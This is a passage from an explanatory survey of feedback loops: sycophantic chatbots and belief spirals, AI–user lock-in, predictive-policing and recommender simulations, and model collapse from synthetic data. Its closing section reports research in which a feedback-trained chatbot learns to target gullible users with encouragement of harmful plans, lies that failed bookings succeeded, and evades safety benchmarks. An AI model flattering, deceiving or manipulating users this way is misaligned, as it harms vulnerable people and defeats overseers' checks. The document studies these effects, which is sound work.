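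The experiment shows that accurate examples can keep people from correcting a mistake, but it lasted about five minutes and used a puzzle known for leading people to guess too narrowly. When examples were chosen to contradict people's guesses, 14.1 per cent found the rule, which was not significantly more than the 8.4 per cent. Choosing examples independently of people's beliefs made a clearer difference than choosing examples to contradict them.

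Evidence from ordinary decisions points the other way. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 tasks, such as dividing money or forecasting share prices. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. It offered 63 per cent more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who chatted ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who did not. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 per cent expected people to move further apart. A version instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but did not leave them further apart than having no chat.

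Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. People who used AI at least weekly converged more, which fits that explanation. If it is right, the naive user is a poor model of an experienced one. But the chatbot also raised some arguments against people's leanings, and in the model even a naive user moves towards the truth on average if the sycophancy rate is low enough. Each decision involved only one conversation, so the experiment could not show what happens over 100 rounds. A spiral that affects one person in a hundred would also barely change an average across 1,500 people.

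Warning people doesn't seem to make them behave like the model's informed user. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people that compared three labels with no label. The mildest disclosed that the user was talking to an AI, and the strongest warned of sycophancy and its effects on relationships and well-being. Labels changed how people saw the chatbot and reduced their dependence on it, but didn't change how much it influenced them. Perhaps people had already discounted the flattery as far as they could. Or they may have believed the warning without knowing how to correct for the sycophancy, since the model's informed user does a calculation that nobody could do in their head.

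### Friends and other sources

The user in the model learns about the supplement only from the chatbot. Suppose she also sees honest outside evidence, such as an impartially chosen study, and gives it the same weight as a reply. When she is nearly certain of the falsehood, 64 per cent of the fully sycophantic factual chatbot's replies support it and 36 per cent oppose it, a margin of 28 points. Outside studies favour the truth by 60 to 40, a margin of 20 points.

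One outside study per reply therefore raises the turning point from 71 to about 92 per cent confidence. With more than 1.4, there is no turning point, and the evidence favours the truth on average however sure she is. A fully sycophantic chatbot that fabricates is harder to offset because it supports a nearly certain user almost every time. She would need more than five outside studies per reply.

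The result for factual chatbots thus depends heavily on the user's isolation. It applies better to someone who has withdrawn from other people or rejects anything that contradicts the chatbot. It should not be applied to someone who asks a chatbot about a supplement and then talks to a pharmacist. Friends who share the user's belief, or articles found by searching for "benefits of" the supplement, do not provide the independent evidence that a pharmacist does.

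Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, reach a similar conclusion with a continuous model. Write H for the logarithm of the user's odds on the false belief, so that zero means undecided. In the simplest version,

rate of change of H = aH − 2r sinh(H)

The first term is the chatbot's reinforcement. Its strength, a, is how much the chatbot echoes the user, multiplied by how much she likes flattery. The second term pulls her back towards indecision, with a strength set by r. (sinh(H) is close to H near zero and grows much faster further out.) If a is less than 2r, a belief in either direction fades, but if a is greater, she moves away from indecision and settles on one side, which may be the false one.

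A chatbot that cherry-picks facts to match a user's current belief adds to a. Suppose r is 0.5, so the threshold is 1. Flattery of strength 0.8 alone has no lasting effect, but adding 0.3 of cherry-picking brings the total to 1.1, and she settles at about 68 per cent confidence in one view or the other. Strong enough outside evidence can still bring her back. The threshold depends on the assumed pull towards indecision, which the user in the model by Chandra and colleagues doesn't have.

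A sequel, *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), places users in a social network where neighbours influence one another. A few well-connected people who learn the truth can pull everyone else out of a false belief. But the model assumes that these people ignore their neighbours and grow steadily more convinced of the truth without limit, so they are bound to persuade everyone else eventually. The paper's contribution is to show how long this takes.

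The effect can also spread to users' friends. Konigsberg had each simulated user talk to a friend for ten rounds after using the chatbot. At a π of 0.8, friends of naive users ended up 9.8 percentage points less confident of the truth than if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot. The gap for friends of informed users was almost as large, at 9.4 points. Konigsberg concludes that vigilance protects the user but hardly anyone else.

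That reading is too strong, because much of the 9.4 points reflects missing information, not a false belief passed on. An informed user who distrusts her chatbot stays undecided, and in this model an undecided person passes on evenly mixed evidence, from which her friend learns nothing. The 9.4 points are measured against a friend who hears from someone who has learned the truth. Konigsberg's result for factual chatbots is more encouraging. At a π of 1, a naive user's friend lost only 1.6 points, compared with 11.4 when the chatbot could fabricate.

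Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Playing games with knowledge*, tried to stop spirals within the conversation. They kept the simulated user but replaced the simple chatbot with OpenAI's GPT-4o, set up to be highly sycophantic. Without any intervention, every conversation ended in a spiral, which they defined as more than 90 per cent confidence. They then added a system that saved the user's beliefs when she was still open-minded and restored them if she seemed to be seeking validation. This cut the rate of spirals to 16.5 per cent.

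No developer could do this with real people, because their beliefs can't be read exactly or restored. The system would also undo well-founded confidence, because it has no information about which beliefs are true. In the simpler simulations, another controller eliminated spirals, but only by keeping users' beliefs close to 50 per cent, so they learned almost nothing.

### Lock-in across a population

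Chandra and colleagues keep the sycophancy rate fixed. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gallacher extended this model so that the rate rises with the user's satisfaction, which speeds up the spiral. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) had earlier modelled a larger loop, in which an AI learns from its users' beliefs and the users learn from the AI.

In one model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement in every round. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and announces the result, which people combine with their own measurements. They treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence.

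Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives each person's belief and λ₂ the weight that each person gives the AI's. A trip from people to the AI and back multiplies the recycled confidence by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this product is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add to knowledge only at a steady rate and so soon stop mattering. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then never converges on the true value. The group does converge if the product is 1 or less. With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, the product is 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21, and recycled confidence grows about 45-fold in 20 trips around the loop. With both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81, and recycled confidence shrinks toward zero.

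How easily this condition is met depends on how the AI weighs a crowd's beliefs. If it averages them, λ₁ is 1 ÷ (N − 1), and lock-in requires λ₂ to be above 1, which means that people trust the AI more than themselves. The theorem also doesn't establish how wrong the locked-in answer is. If 100 people's first measurements are each off by about 10 units at random, their average is off by only about 1. The group's certainty is the more serious problem, because it becomes so strong that later evidence can't correct even a large error.

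Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. One hundred copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that only summarised their views. On all four topics tested, opinions converged near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can operate through language as well as numbers, but the researchers gave the authority no knowledge of its own and told the copies how much to trust it. Language models may also give in to an authority more easily than people do.

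The closest thing to real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models. About 167,000 people had these conversations through a third-party website over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, variety on these subjects fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. They then looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched model versions, since most other influences change gradually. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three switches.

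A further test followed the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for who they were. All six versions pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the version using the main measure was not (p = 0.07). The six versions use overlapping data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Even a firm decline would not establish lock-in. Messages show what people ask about, and someone can ask about fewer moral topics without changing their mind on any of them. A new version may also be better at certain tasks and attract different requests, changing the trend even if the model had learned nothing from its users. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and propose a randomised test with a browser extension that alters chatbots' replies, similar to one Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used to rearrange search results.

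## Simulations of recommenders and police patrols that learn from their own effects

In the lock-in model, people and an AI mistook their own earlier beliefs for new evidence. Records of behaviour can mislead in a similar way. Police find crime where they patrol, and a video site's data on what people like comes mostly from videos it has already shown them. If developers retrain a system on such records as though they were a fair sample, the neighbourhoods or videos that got attention early tend to keep getting it.

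Researchers have often studied these loops in simulations, where they can change one thing and rerun everything else, because nobody can rerun a real city or shopping site to see what a different system would have done.

### Patrols drawn from an urn

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modelled software that uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. They represented the records as an urn, a standard device in probability theory, with a red ball for each recorded crime in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Each day the department draws a ball, sends its only officer to the district of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

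Suppose the two districts have the same amount of crime and start with one record each. The table shows what happens if the first three finds are all in A.

| Finds so far | Records for A | Records for B | Chance that the next patrol goes to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 80% |

This run has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or one in four, and the same run in B is just as likely. Each new record matters less as the urn fills, so the split eventually settles, but it has no tendency to move towards half. Every long-run split is equally likely, so half of all such cities would end up sending more than three quarters of their patrols to one district. A longer history doesn't help if it is lopsided. With 60 records for A and 40 for B, A's long-run share of patrols averages 60 per cent even though crime is equal. If the officer instead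 went to a random district each day, the records would converge on the true, equal split.

Now suppose that a patrol has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in A and an 11 per cent chance in B. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of patrols then approaches 100 per cent. If patrols start evenly split, 52.4 per cent of the finds come from B. Once 52.4 per cent of patrols go to B, 54.8 per cent of new finds come from B, and so on.

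The theorem describes what happens if patrols continue forever, and a small gap can take a very long time to matter. Ignoring chance, a department that started with one record per district would need about 79 years of daily patrols before two thirds of them went to B. Larger gaps matter sooner. Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with estimates of drug use in two districts of Oakland, California, where the busier district had 56.7 per cent of the incidents. Each record had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing every day, to mimic software that gives old crimes less weight. Over 1,000 simulated days, the busier district's share of patrols converged on 100 per cent.

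Whether this counts as a failure depends on what patrols are for. Ensign and colleagues assume that police should be spread in proportion to crime. But a department that cared only about finds per patrol would do slightly better as it abandoned district A, going from 10.5 to 11 finds per hundred patrols.

### Discounting finds from heavily patrolled districts

Residents also report crimes, and in the model their reports don't depend on where the officer went. If the department gives these reports the same weight as crimes officers discover, B's long-run share of patrols falls from 100 per cent to about 54 per cent, close to its 52.4 per cent share of the crime. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports don't remove the error entirely. The result assumes that reports match the true crime rate in both districts, but the researchers cite evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

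Their correction discards some of the officers' finds. The department keeps each find with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. Suppose that crime is equal, with a 10 per cent chance of a find per patrol, and that 900 of 1,000 patrols went to A. Officers make 90 finds in A and 10 in B. The department keeps 10 per cent of the finds from A and 90 per cent of those from B, which leaves nine from each. In general, the districts gain new records at these rates:

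A: share of patrols in A × crime rate in A × share of patrols in B

B: share of patrols in B × crime rate in B × share of patrols in A

The two shares appear in both lines, so they cancel, and only the crime rates affect the result. The method discards 82 of the 100 finds in this example. An older technique from survey statistics keeps them all and divides each district's count by the chance of a patrol there, which gives 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 for A and 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 for B.

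A police force could apply the correction to commercial software without access to its code, because the correction only filters the software's input. Ensign and colleagues tried this with PredPol, a program that police in Los Angeles and other American cities were using at the time. In 300 simulated one-year runs, the uncorrected predictions swung widely, while the corrected ones fluctuated around the true ratio. But the correction adjusts only for how often officers visit a district. If they search more people per visit in A, the corrected records will still overstate crime in A.

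### Recommenders that make people more alike

A recommender chooses which products, films or posts to show each user. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed. In each round, ten new items appeared and every user chose one, based on how much they expected to like it and how high it was in the list. To be chosen over the first item, the tenth had to appeal to the user more than six times as much. Four recommenders used common methods, such as ranking items by popularity. For comparison, a fifth recommended items at random, and a sixth had perfect information about users' tastes.

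The researchers measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. When they trained each recommender only once, similar users briefly became a little more alike than they would have been with perfect recommendations. When they retrained the recommenders after every round, users kept growing more alike without getting items they liked better. The users who lost most from imperfect recommendations were generally those whose choices had moved closest to their nearest neighbour's.

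It is less clear that the loop caused this. Retraining also gave the recommenders more data and newer items, and an imperfect recommender may make people more alike even without a loop. In *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) isolated the loop's effect by training the same kind of model on ratings of randomly chosen items, which its recommendations couldn't influence. In a simulation built from real film ratings, the model that learned from its own recommendations made users' recommendations more alike than the model trained on random items did. But in a rebuilt version of Chaney and colleagues' simulation, it made them less alike, so feedback can sometimes reduce homogenization. Krauth and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in simplifications and the amount of data can matter more than the loop.

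In other simulations, feedback loops affected some groups more than others. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started from a million film ratings by 6,040 people, of whom 28 per cent were women. In each of 20 rounds, three recommenders drew up lists, and simulated users added films from those lists to their profiles. The recommenders suggested steadily more popular films and covered less of the catalogue. Women's profiles changed more than men's, moving towards the average of the whole population, which was mostly male. The simulation changed only people's recorded profiles, not their underlying tastes. Users could add only recommended films, so the simulation also leaves out films people find for themselves.

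Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, took the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers and simulated two more years of purchases, retraining the recommender every month. In each simulation, customers followed recommendations at a fixed rate, set anywhere from never to always, and otherwise chose from a mixture of popular, familiar and unfamiliar products. The more often they followed recommendations, the more varied each customer's purchases ended up, but with most recommenders, purchases across all customers became more concentrated on a few products.

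These findings are compatible. Suppose ten shoppers each buy a different product, and a recommender then leads all ten to buy the same three instead. Each shopper now buys three products rather than one, but the group as a whole buys only three different products rather than ten. The effect depends on the recommender. Moving from no recommendations to full reliance on them raised the similarity between customers by 110 per cent with one method and lowered it by 33 per cent with another.

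"Varied" here refers only to how evenly a customer's purchases were spread over the products that customer had bought. Barlacchi and colleagues calculated this using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. A shopper who buys one product 50 times gets the same score as a shopper who buys 50 products once each, because both spread their purchases perfectly evenly. Part of the increase may therefore come from people dividing their purchases more evenly among products they already bought.

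Four months later, the same team revised its conclusion in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), which added music-listening data and followed each simulated group over time instead of comparing groups at the end. Individual diversity fell month after month, however often people followed recommendations, and the team calls the earlier increase illusory. But diversity fell even when nobody followed recommendations, and the recommender cannot have caused the fall in that case. Much of the fall may come from the simulation's assumption that customers often return to what they bought before. On the music data, people who relied more on recommendations still ended with more evenly spread listening than people who used none, so a recommender can leave people with more variety than they would have had without it, even if their variety declines over time.

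### Recommenders that change what people want

In most of these simulations, recommendations change what people choose but not what they like. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let interests change too. Their simulated user has an interest level μ in each of 100 items and sees five at a time. The probability of a click is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−μ)), which is 50 per cent when μ is 0 and 73 per cent when it is 1. For an item that clicks reinforce, a click raises μ by a small amount δ, and ignoring the item lowers μ by δ. The average change is then

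δ × (probability of a click − probability of no click)

This is 0.46δ at μ = 1 and −0.46δ at μ = −1. Mild interest and mild dislike both tend to become strong.

The researchers call interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they started. Interests degenerated under every recommender they tried on a fixed set of items, though most slowly under one that recommended at random. A recommender that always knew the user's current interests drove them to extremes faster than recommenders that had to learn them. Under every recommender except the random one, the user's strongest interests and the recommended items soon narrowed to the same five items.

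The result follows from the assumption that clicking makes people more interested. In a simpler version of the model, interest follows the equation

μ(t+1) = (1 + k) × μ(t) + b

This is the worked example's equation for daily use, with k in place of g, so interest settles at a fixed level if k is slightly negative, meaning that people gradually tire of an item. Jiang and colleagues point out that nobody can observe interests directly, and they did not estimate k for real users. They also treat items as unrelated to one another. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that many recommenders rely on similarities between items and between users.

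A simulation like this shows that a mechanism is enough to produce an outcome, but not how strong the mechanism is in real life. The result most often depends on the assumption about how people respond to what a system shows them. Chaney and colleagues assumed that users strongly favor items at the top of the list (though they report that other strengths led to the same findings), Mansoury and colleagues gave users no source of films besides the recommender, and Jiang and colleagues assumed that exposure reinforces itself. Experiments on real platforms can measure these responses.

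When a recommender changes users' preferences, its rating can depend on whether it is judged by their old preferences or their new ones. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll and colleagues, 2022) compared simulated recommenders with and without a penalty for shifting preferences. The recommender without the penalty scored higher by the preferences users ended up with (7.49 against 5.28) but much lower by the preferences they started with (−0.08 against 6.21). A company that surveyed its current users would see only the first comparison and conclude that the penalty was a mistake.

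Original preferences aren't always the right standard either, since someone who has come to love opera would not want recommendations based on their earlier tastes. The comparison also included the preferences that users would have developed under random recommendations. The recommender with the penalty scored higher by that standard too, 4.57 to −1.09.

### Random recommendations, reweighting and control

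The most direct way to weaken the loop is to recommend some things at random. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, give an example in which a user's opinion x lies between 0 and 1 and moves towards the content r that she sees:

x(t+1) = (1 − α) × x(t) + α × r

The recommender shows r = 1 to everyone whose opinion is above 0.5 and r = 0 to everyone else. With α at 0.1, two people who start at 0.55 and 0.45 reach 0.84 and 0.16 after ten steps and then approach 1 and 0. If a fifth of the recommendations are random, their opinions hover around 0.9 and 0.1. Even if half are random, the averages are 0.75 and 0.25, still much further apart than at the start. Random content also reduces engagement in this model, which assumes that people engage most with what they agree with. De Pasquale and colleagues note that real people also engage with things that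 enrage them.

When Jiang and colleagues added slight random errors to a recommender that had accurate information about the user's interests, those interests became extreme faster, because the errors uncovered items that reinforced themselves more strongly. Larger errors slowed the process. A steady supply of new items worked better, provided the recommender showed them to the user. One method that always showed untried items first nearly stopped the drift, whereas the recommender with accurate information kept returning to the items it ranked highest, however many new ones arrived.

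Users won't put up with many random recommendations, so researchers have also tried reweighting the data, as in the policing correction. Krauth and colleagues weight each rating according to how unlikely the system was to recommend that item to that user. In one simulated test, this cut the average squared error of predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82, compared with 1.90 for the best earlier correction. It also made recommendations less alike in the simulation built from film ratings, but more alike in the one designed by Chaney and colleagues. Chaney and colleagues had found in a preliminary test that reweighting reduced homogenization in their simulation. The two teams used different weights and measured similarity differently, which may explain the conflict.

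Reweighting cannot recover information that nobody collected, and it can give a few records enormous influence. If an item had a one in 1,000 chance of appearing, a single accidental click on it counts 1,000 times. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020) discuss this problem in testing in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*. Developers often score a new recommender on clicks collected while an old one was running, so the new one scores better if it resembles the old one. Jadidinejad and colleagues instead grouped the records by how heavily the old system had promoted the items. On two datasets that included feedback on random items, this brought the ranking of recommenders 14 and 40 per cent closer to the ranking from the random items.

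Better data would not prevent every harm. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a platform with 210 users, 200 of whom prefer one popular creator. The other ten prefer a niche creator, whose work is worth 0.9 to them, compared with 0.2 for the popular creator's. A perfectly accurate recommender gives everyone their favourite, so the niche creator gets under 5 per cent of the recommendations. Creators in this model tend to quit if they get less than 10 per cent. Once the niche creator quits, the best the ten users can get is 0.2, even though each earlier recommendation was the best available for the person who received it.

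The platform could guarantee every creator 10 per cent of recommendations, but it would then also have to promote a third creator whose work hardly anyone wants. A guarantee in proportion to demand keeps the niche creator without promoting the third. The platform also doesn't have to meet its target at every moment. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a controller that tracks how much exposure each group of items has had and raises the scores of any group that has fallen behind:

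adjusted score = relevance + γ × shortfall so far

where γ sets how strongly the controller reacts. If sports videos are behind on Friday, they can catch up at the weekend, when more sports fans visit and the extra exposure costs little. Like the running budget for harms that add up, this is a rule about the state that the platform can apply to each output.

Someone still has to choose the controller's target, and the best choice depends on which harm matters most. If the unpopular third creator were the only source of some political viewpoint, a guarantee based on demand would let that viewpoint disappear from the platform.

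## Experiments on models trained on their own output or on user approval

The simulated recommenders learned from choices that they had already influenced. Something similar can happen when developers train language models on web pages that earlier models wrote. Hardt's proof that such training stabilizes assumes unlimited data, but real training sets are finite and can omit rare things entirely.

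*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the problem with a die. Someone rolls it ten times and never gets a 2, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. A new die made to match those ten rolls can never show a 2, and neither can any die copied from it.

### Why rare cases vanish

Suppose a model writes 100 documents, each with a 1 per cent chance of being about a certain rare disease. The next model learns only from those documents and reproduces their topics in the same proportions. The chance that none of the 100 is about the disease is 0.99^100, or 37 per cent. If that happens, no later model will write about it. If two documents are about the disease, the next model starts from 2 per cent, and the share can change again with each later model.

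| Generations | Chance that the disease has disappeared |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 84% |

Across many such chains of models, the average share of documents about the disease stays at 1 per cent, because a few chains produce far too many of them. One chain in a hundred eventually produces nothing else. Every document could be accurate, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would find no fault. To detect the loss, the reviewer would have to count topics across many documents. Larger samples make this disease less likely to vanish, but rarer ones are still at risk. With 10,000 documents per generation, a disease that appears once in 10,000 has the same 37 per cent chance of vanishing in the first round.

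In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this process model collapse. Models first lose information about rare cases, which the paper calls early collapse. By late collapse, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less. Sampling error is the main cause, but errors also arise when a model is too simple to represent its data or when the training method is imperfect.

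One experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. Researchers trained the first version on Wikipedia text and each later version on text generated by its predecessor. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The first version scored 34, and later versions scored 20 to 28 points worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

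Any reader would have noticed that the text about jackrabbits was faulty. But later generations of the model also produced more of the text to which the original model assigned the highest probability, so a check on whether each passage looked typical could have passed more of their output even as its variety shrank.

### What keeping the original data does

When Shumailov and colleagues mixed a random 10 per cent of the original data into each round, performance fell only slightly. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, explain why keeping old data helps. In their mathematical model, each generation fits a linear relationship to its training data and then produces a new batch of data with fresh random noise. Let c be the first model's error. If each batch replaces the previous one, the error after n generations is

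c × n

If the batches accumulate alongside the original data, it is

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

With accumulation, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the training set when it arrives, so its noise moves the model only 1/i as far as it would with replacement and adds only 1/i² as much squared error. After 100 generations, replacement has multiplied the squared error by 100 and accumulation by 1.63. The multiple for accumulation never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

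Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters, which they trained on simple children's stories. Test loss rose when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. This wasn't only because accumulation gave the models more data. When the researchers enlarged the replacement sets to the same size, performance still got worse, though more slowly. (The "original" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment is about keeping the first dataset, whoever wrote it.)

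In a test on 200,000 pictures of faces, models trained on accumulated data still generated faces that varied in major ways, such as gender, but they no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. Their average error rose much more slowly than when new data replaced the old, so someone tracking only that figure could have missed the loss. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that accumulating synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data, even if its error stays bounded.

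### When datasets become more biased

Accumulation doesn't necessarily stop a bias from growing either. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) imagine photographs of female healthcare workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always chooses the more likely label calls every woman a nurse. If people post those labels online and the developer trains the next model on them, the share of women labeled as nurses in the dataset rises.

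A model that instead labelled a random two thirds as nurses would leave the share unchanged. But it would be right only 56 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent for the model that always outputs "nurse". A developer who scored labels one at a time would therefore choose the model that makes the dataset more biased.

Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how far this can go. In each round, people label m new examples and the current model labels k. If a model's bias never exceeds that of its training data by more than δ, the total increase in bias is at most

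δ × (m + k) / m

The limit is 5δ if models label 80 per cent of new examples and 2δ if they label half. It therefore depends on both the first model's distortion, δ, and the share of new examples that humans label.

One experiment tested this on photographs of activities in which most of the people were women, such as cooking. The dataset labelled 70 per cent of the people female, but the first model labelled 90 per cent female, so δ was already about 20 points. After 16 rounds, the share labelled female had reached 97 per cent when models labelled 80 per cent of new examples, and 95 per cent when they labelled half. For activities in which most of the people were men, the labels became more male. The two errors could partly cancel in a check of the overall share of women.

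An image classifier with a small δ did much better. Half its original pictures showed dogs, and after many rounds in which the model supplied 80 per cent of the labels, the share it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Its accuracy rose by 1.6 points because the dataset kept growing, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the shift towards dogs.

All these datasets kept the original examples and gained new human labels every round. The results probably differ from Gerstgrasser and colleagues' because the story-writing models sampled from the possible outputs, while the photograph labeller chose the most likely answer. Taori and Hashimoto found a similar difference in text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. When it sampled its words, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched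 for the most likely sentence, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7. The search method also made the output less toxic over time, because the first model was already less toxic than its training data and the loop amplified that difference.

### Collapse in practice

Researchers have disagreed about collapse partly because they define it differently. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment on images of faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had increased, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because the increase had stopped.

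Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming results assume that developers throw away all their old data after each model, which they don't. They expect models to lose some rare material, but they don't expect a catastrophic loss of performance. They also calculate that, with realistic amounts of text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse, the point at which a model can produce only one thing. But a single rare topic can vanish in the first generation, as the disease example shows.

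According to *Context Collapse* (2026), researchers have proved that as little as 0.1 per cent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving. This is still compatible with a bounded error, because a model can stop improving without getting worse at every round. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers networks of models that train on one another's output. In these networks, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if all of that data comes from stable sources.

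Developers also create synthetic text deliberately, and it can help. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. When the synthetic text was newly generated textbooks, a model trained on one third textbooks eventually beat one trained on web pages, but a model trained on two thirds textbooks did worse. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) also found that synthetic text worked better when mixed with original web text than by itself. Kang and colleagues trained only one generation of models on generated text, so their results can't show what happens when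 each generation learns from the last.

Developers who collect text from the web now get a good deal of AI-generated text, whether they want it or not. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* and estimated that about 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

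Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) gives a lower figure for English-language pages, with signs of AI authorship on roughly 10 per cent of 10,000 pages sampled in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Pew relied on one detector, while Visokay and colleagues combined two and corrected for their errors, which may explain part of the gap. Pew found such signs on more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. The marketing firm Graphite had earlier found about as many AI-generated articles as human ones among new articles from late 2024 on, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

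These figures don't measure the share of generated text in a training set, because developers filter what they collect and keep older data. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text appears on 11.6 per cent of pages from the best-connected sites and 27.5 per cent of pages from the least connected. A developer who favours well-known sites would therefore collect less AI text, but might also miss the small sites that cover rare subjects.

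If Taori and Hashimoto's limit applied to web text, the total bias could reach 1.5 times the first model's distortion if a third of new data were generated text, and ten times if 90 per cent were. At the one-third share, reducing the first model's distortion would matter more than breaking the loop.

### Learning which users to manipulate

Developers can also train models on users' reactions, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained chatbot from Meta. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers repeatedly trained the chatbot to give more replies like those the users had liked and fewer like those they had disliked, until satisfaction stopped rising.

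In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. Within a few rounds the chatbot learned to encourage them. In another, users asked a chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

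Since most people wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, Williams and colleagues next divided the simulated users into two groups. The first group rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The other group was independent and preferred sound advice. Even when just 2 per cent of users belonged to the first group, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving the other 98 per cent appropriate advice. This also happened when the descriptions did not say that the users were gullible.

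If the chatbot encouraged harm in every conversation with the 2 per cent and in none of the others, a reviewer who read 100 random conversations would find two bad ones on average and would have a 13 per cent chance of finding none. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity were even less useful, because the chatbot trained with 2 per cent of such users scored no differently on them from the original.

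A rule such as "never encourage drug use" would have caught these replies if someone had applied it to the right conversations. The tests failed because the benchmarks did not include users like the ones the chatbot had learned to exploit. This makes the case easier to fix than the cancer survivor's, where each reply could be harmless by itself. The booking setting is harder to fix because the chatbot sometimes discouraged the trip instead of lying. For example, it asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather, which breaks no obvious rule.

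Williams and colleagues tried several remedies, with mixed results. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, did little to reduce harmful replies to vulnerable users but improved benchmark scores, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but in the booking task, instead of lying, the chatbot tried more often to talk users out of booking. Asking the chatbot to reason before replying rarely prevented harmful replies, because it almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user.

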